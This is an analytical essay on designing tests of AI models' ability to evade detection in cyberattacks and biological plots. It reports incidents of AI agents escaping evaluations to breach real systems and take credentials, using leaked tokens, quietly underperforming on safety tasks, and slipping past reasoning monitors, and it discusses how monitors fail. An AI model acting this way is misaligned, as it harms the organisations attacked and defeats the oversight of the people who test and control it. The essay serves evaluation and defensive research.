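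Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, relied largely on its own AI to detect an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity by the models, that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and that the two teams made contact afterwards.

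The agents left both companies plenty to notice. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. OpenAI's technical report says that agents had already caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems in early July. Hugging Face stopped the agents, but found that by then they had reached some internal datasets and several login credentials.

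AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests. OpenAI reports that, while looking for a way into a simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left public, and it also registered accounts with outside services. AISI reported a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's finding about concealment doesn't cover that incident, which Anthropic plans to assess later.

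After the incidents, Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. It says its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch such behaviour. A second set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, so a provider's monitoring can fail even without deliberate evasion.

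## Whether evasion can be tested validly and safely

Evaluators already have the tools to test evasion on a cyber range, but it is harder to get a result that holds for other networks and defenders. No biology test closely resembles a real plot, and in biology testing the defences is probably more useful than testing the model.

### Four designs for a cyber range

The cheapest design is to run security software during the attack and count the alerts afterwards, which requires little more than a software licence and some analysis. The count measures how visible the model was to that software, and collecting it doesn't affect C as long as the software only records. But it can't show what a security team would have done, since real teams sometimes ignore a thousand alerts for hours. A high count may also reflect habits of the model that an attacker could correct by asking it to be stealthy.

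Evaluators could instead end the run once alerts reach a set limit. The attack then fails if the model triggers too many alerts, so the success rate estimates P for a defender who always reacts at once. This needs a live alert feed and a defensible limit, since almost every attacker fails under a very strict limit and a very loose one has no effect.

Ending the run also assumes that a response ends the attack, which isn't always true. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes simulated attacks by the US government's cybersecurity agency on real organisations. One organisation's security team isolated all three machines that the testers had first compromised, but other gaps in its defences remained, and the testers also gained control of the system that manages its accounts.

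Recording the time of each alert would be more informative than stopping the run. Suppose a model triggers its first serious alert after two hours and finishes after five. A team that needs one hour to respond would have interrupted it, but a team that needs four would not. Evaluators can apply any response time to the same runs, although they can't see how the model would have reacted to the interruption.

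Evaluators could observe that reaction by using human or AI responders. Human responders are expensive, and they know that a test is under way, whereas a real security team spends most of its time on false alarms. Evaluators could mix in runs with no attacker and count how often the responders cut off legitimate activity. AI responders are much cheaper and can complete hundreds of runs, but one that shuts down every server will score well if the test network has no users whose work would be disrupted.

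The most informative design runs the same attack with and without responders. Without the undefended runs, evaluators can't tell whether the responders stopped the model or the network was too hard for it. The main drawback is that this design needs twice as many runs. The comparison can still mislead if responders strengthen the network as well as watch it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used this design, but its AI defenders did both, so the drop in success combines a lower C with a lower U. A third set of runs, on the strengthened network with nobody watching, would separate the two.

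### Forty runs, worked through

Suppose evaluators run one model 20 times on a range without responders and 20 times on the same range with them. The responders are allowed to disconnect the model but not to strengthen the network beforehand. The model succeeds 18 times without responders and 6 times with them.

| Quantity | Result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, success without responders | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
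| P, success with responders | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| U, the second divided by the first | 0.30 ÷ 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.66 |

The responders clearly made a difference, but they might stop anywhere from one in three to five in six of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With 100 runs of each kind and the same success rates, the interval for U would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.45.

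Computing costs are manageable. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, so 40 such runs would cost about $6,700. But at the model's median run time, a security team might have to provide up to 308 hours of cover for the 20 defended runs, or up to 1,540 hours for 100.

The intervals also reflect only the variation between runs on one network. Results can differ widely between networks, so four runs on each of ten networks would probably be better evidence about real attacks than 40 runs on one.

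None of these runs measures uplift, which requires a comparison with people who don't have the model. Suppose human attackers without AI succeed in eight of 20 attempts on the undefended range and four of 20 on the defended one, so their C is 0.4 and their U is 0.5. The model would then do 2.25 times as well as the people on the undefended range but only 1.5 times as well on the defended one, because the responders stop it more often.

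These figures are far too imprecise to support a conclusion. The 95% interval for the 1.5-fold advantage runs from 0.5 to 4.5. The ratio of the model's U to the human U is 0.67, with an interval from about 0.2 to 2.3, so the model could be much easier or much harder to stop than the people. Even with 100 attempts in each of the four groups, the interval for this ratio would be 0.38 to 1.16, which still includes 1, meaning no difference.

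Human attempts are also slow. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, so 40 attempts could take 800 hours of skilled work. People also remember how they got in, unlike a model that starts each run with no memory of the last, so evaluators would need 40 people or a supply of equally difficult networks.

A proper uplift trial would compare people using AI with similar people without it, because most attackers will supervise the model to some extent. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. Evaluators could learn more from a small trial by measuring the time to the first serious alert rather than just success or failure.

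### The defender in the test

A value of U depends on both the attacker and the defender, so evaluators need several defenders, including at least one that resembles the organisations they are worried about. A staging copy of a real system, like the one AISI used for its cloud exercise, gives realistic monitoring, but only for one organisation.

AI defenders raise a further problem because they change. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that attackers and defenders draw on the same improvements in AI, so a range with AI defenders should stay difficult as models advance. That would solve the problem of ranges that every new model completes. But a steady score could then hide a large change in the attacker, as in this invented example:

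| | Last year's defender | This year's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacker | 30% | 10% |
| This year's attacker | 70% | 30% |

If evaluators always use the latest defender, they will report 30% in both years, even though the attacker has become much more dangerous to any organisation that still has last year's defences. Evaluators can detect this change by testing new attackers against both the latest defender and an old one kept unchanged. They also need to know how quickly real organisations adopt AI defenders, because a test against the newest one will understate the danger to slow adopters.

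### Problems with commercial security software

A commercial defender is difficult to keep unchanged, as Prinos and Brush found when they tested two AI agents that configured Microsoft's endpoint defences against a fixed automated attacker.

On 18 May 2026, a baseline run recorded 111 automatic containment events. Two days later, a run on the same network with the same settings recorded 991. Prinos and Brush attribute the change to the product's automated component, which also began taking new kinds of action. However, they were not yet fully clearing old alerts between runs, so earlier attacks may have contributed. After they introduced the full clean-up, two more baseline runs recorded 2 and 71 events.

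That variation could easily exceed the difference between two models. If evaluators tested one model on Monday and another on Wednesday, the second might look much easier to stop only because the software had become more aggressive. Alternating between the models, and between defended and undefended runs, would spread such changes across both models and both conditions.

The logs were also hard to interpret. The product reports some kinds of block at most once an hour for each program, because its makers designed the logs for analysts rather than experiments. For the two rules that the AI agents used most, the median gap between an attacker's action and the matching log entry was between 8 and 24 minutes. One rule fired 55 times, mostly in response to ordinary system activity, so counting its alerts as detections would have overstated how often the software detected attacks.

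The attacker's records contained 15 actions that the defences appeared to have prevented, but the product's logs showed no matching block for two of them. Prinos and Brush therefore recommend checking the defender's logs against the attacker's records. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate how often the logs miss a block.

Prinos and Brush left the automated component on. Turning it off would have made the experiment more repeatable, but it is fully on by default, so the result might not have applied to ordinary customers. They did turn off protection that depends on Microsoft's cloud service, because Microsoft can change it at any time. Similarly, Zorz reports that on Zero Energy, AISI disabled a built-in Windows protection that did not work well with its virtual machines. Changes like these make a test easier to run but leave the network less protected than a real one.

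### Models that hold back or break out

A low evasion score might also mean that the model didn't try. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The same model had a low Evasion score in Irregular's tests. A general reluctance to attack can't explain that score, because the model scored perfectly on the other short tasks, but a specific reluctance to hide could.

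Evaluators can check whether a model scored below its ability by briefly training it on similar tasks or changing the instructions, then testing it again. If the score jumps, the first score was too low. Otherwise, they have somewhat better evidence that the model lacks the skill, but not proof.

Some agents may do well on evasion tests for reasons other than skill at evasion. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that agents looked up published solutions and went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. An agent that has looked up the solution has less need to probe the network, so it may seem stealthier than it is.

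Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less realistic. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. After reporting the incident in August, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations before resuming most of its testing around the end of September. Zero Energy ran with no internet access, according to Thesis9.

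Evasion tests need particular care because evaluators ask the model to avoid monitoring while relying on monitoring to keep the test safe. The safety monitors should be separate from the ones the model is trying to evade, and they should not be the only barrier between the model and the outside world.

### Substitutes in biology

Evaluators can't run a biological plot with and without police, so they have to measure parts of the problem indirectly.

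Researchers could ask people to plan, with or without AI, a harmless project that raises similar practical questions, and then ask experts how likely it is that somebody would notice and report it. Nobody would have to design a weapon. The method costs little more than existing plan-writing trials and could cover detection by suppliers, neighbours and police together. But it measures opinion, and the two groups of experts in Amazon's trial disagreed widely about the same plans. A harmless project might also arouse less suspicion than a dangerous one, and the experts can't easily correct for that.

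Exercises with suppliers and police would test actual behaviour instead of relying on opinion. With the authorities' approval, researchers could place controlled orders for harmless products, or give investigators a fictional case and see which clues they follow up. The FBI-approved test of DNA suppliers shows that such exercises are possible. However, they take time away from real cases, and staff who know about an exercise may be more alert than usual.

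Sample size is a more basic limit. Suppose suppliers normally refuse half of suspicious orders of a certain kind, and AI help lowers that to 30%. Researchers would need about 93 orders with AI and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the effect were smaller. The DNA test involved only 38 suppliers, so researchers would have to order from the same suppliers repeatedly, which would soon make them suspicious of the exercise.

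Researchers can also test the controls without a model. They can check whether screening software flags known test cases, whether staff escalate a worrying order, and how long the police take to act on a report. These tests show where the defences are weak, so the people responsible can fix them before anything is published. The results are useful whichever model an attacker uses, including untested ones. However, they can't give an uplift figure, because the tests don't measure what AI changes.

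Testing controls probably deserves most of the effort, because it improves the defences even if the risk estimate stays uncertain.

### The case against building the test

A scored test of concealment could help produce the skill it measures, because developers train models on tasks with automatic scores. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. Agents might beat a public evasion benchmark just as quickly, and those that did would be better at hiding.

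Models trained on an evasion test might learn to satisfy the scorer instead of evading detection. Dawson and Wood leave to future work whether agents could learn to look stealthy to AI judges while making the same mistakes. They also leave open whether endpoint defences would catch the failures the judges found. Such training could therefore produce a misleading score, a more dangerous model, or both.

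The test materials are a hazard too. A complete record of successful runs would be a manual for evading detection, a detailed account of failures would show attackers what to avoid, and even a ranking of models could help them choose one.

The usual reply is that evaluators can publish success counts without describing the model's methods. For example, if a model succeeded in 18 of 20 undefended runs and 6 of 20 defended ones, readers could see how much the defense mattered without learning what the model did in those six. Evaluators can also describe the defense in general terms, such as commercial endpoint software with default settings and two analysts on duty, without naming the product.

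This deals with most of the risk of publishing a manual, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on its own test. Developers would have to keep the test out of training, which would be easier if an outside body held the tasks.

Evasion testing is also less hazardous in cyber than in biology. A cyberattacker can buy the same security software and practise against it in private, so an evaluator's aggregate results add little to what the attacker can already learn. A biological attacker can't rehearse against the police or place trial orders without risk, so even a rough result about which checks fail could be valuable to them. This is a good reason to run evasion tests in cyber and to restrict them much more in biology.

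### Closed testing

Governments could run the most sensitive tests in secret, using real detection rules, intelligence about past attacks, and investigators who can't discuss their work in public. Axios reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking advanced models.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that secrecy about evaluations may limit hazardous information but makes their quality harder to verify and their results harder to compare. This is especially a problem for evasion tests, because a badly chosen alert limit or a software update during the study could change the result without outsiders knowing.

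Independent reviewers with security clearance could check the logs. Evaluators could also publish the design before the test, including the number of runs, the type of defender and the result that would count as dangerous. Zhang similarly proposes that developers specify the assumed attacker's skills, money and time in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial. The attacker's time matters for evasion because someone with months can work more slowly than someone with a weekend.

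### What frameworks require

Companies' safety policies rarely require evidence about detection. A Frontier Model Forum report lists five capabilities that may indicate a model has crossed a dangerous threshold: planning attacks, finding unknown flaws, developing malware, gaining wider access within a system, and attacking hardened targets autonomously. The list omits evasion, although elsewhere the report includes remaining hidden among the skills that cyber ranges evaluate.

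One of Meta's thresholds refers to a fully patched corporate network with strong login checks, but doesn't mention a security team. Anthropic's threshold refers to detection, but doesn't specify how hard detection must be. Both companies issued revised policies in April 2026, so the wording may have changed.

Zhang reviewed the published policies of twelve developers and found that several don't describe the attacker at all. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them. Without a clear description, evaluators can't judge how much the attacker would lose by getting caught. Zhang adds that governments have mostly required transparency rather than particular technical measures, so developers can largely decide for themselves whether to test evasion.

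Developers could be required to report who or what was watching during each cyber test, whether detection could end the attack, and how many serious alerts the model triggered. This would not require building a new cyber range or revealing any methods.

### Results that would change each view

If a model succeeded almost as often against a competent security team as with nobody watching, on several realistic networks, that would be evidence against the view that undefended scores overstate the danger. A drop like the one from 18 to six, repeated on those networks, would support that view.

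That same result would not show whether AI helps attackers hide. Testing the view that current scores miss this help would mean comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. If responders stopped the AI-assisted group clearly less often, undefended tests would be understating uplift. If they stopped it as often or more often, the view would be much weaker for that kind of attacker.

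The case for leaving detection out of evaluations would be strongest if AI made little difference to how often attackers were stopped and the estimate were precise enough to rule out a large effect. It would also be stronger if attackers routinely finished before anyone could respond. It would fail if adding a detection result changed a decision about releasing a model. In biology, none of the available substitutes is likely to give such a clear answer, though repeated tests of the controls could at least show whether defenders stop many plots or few.
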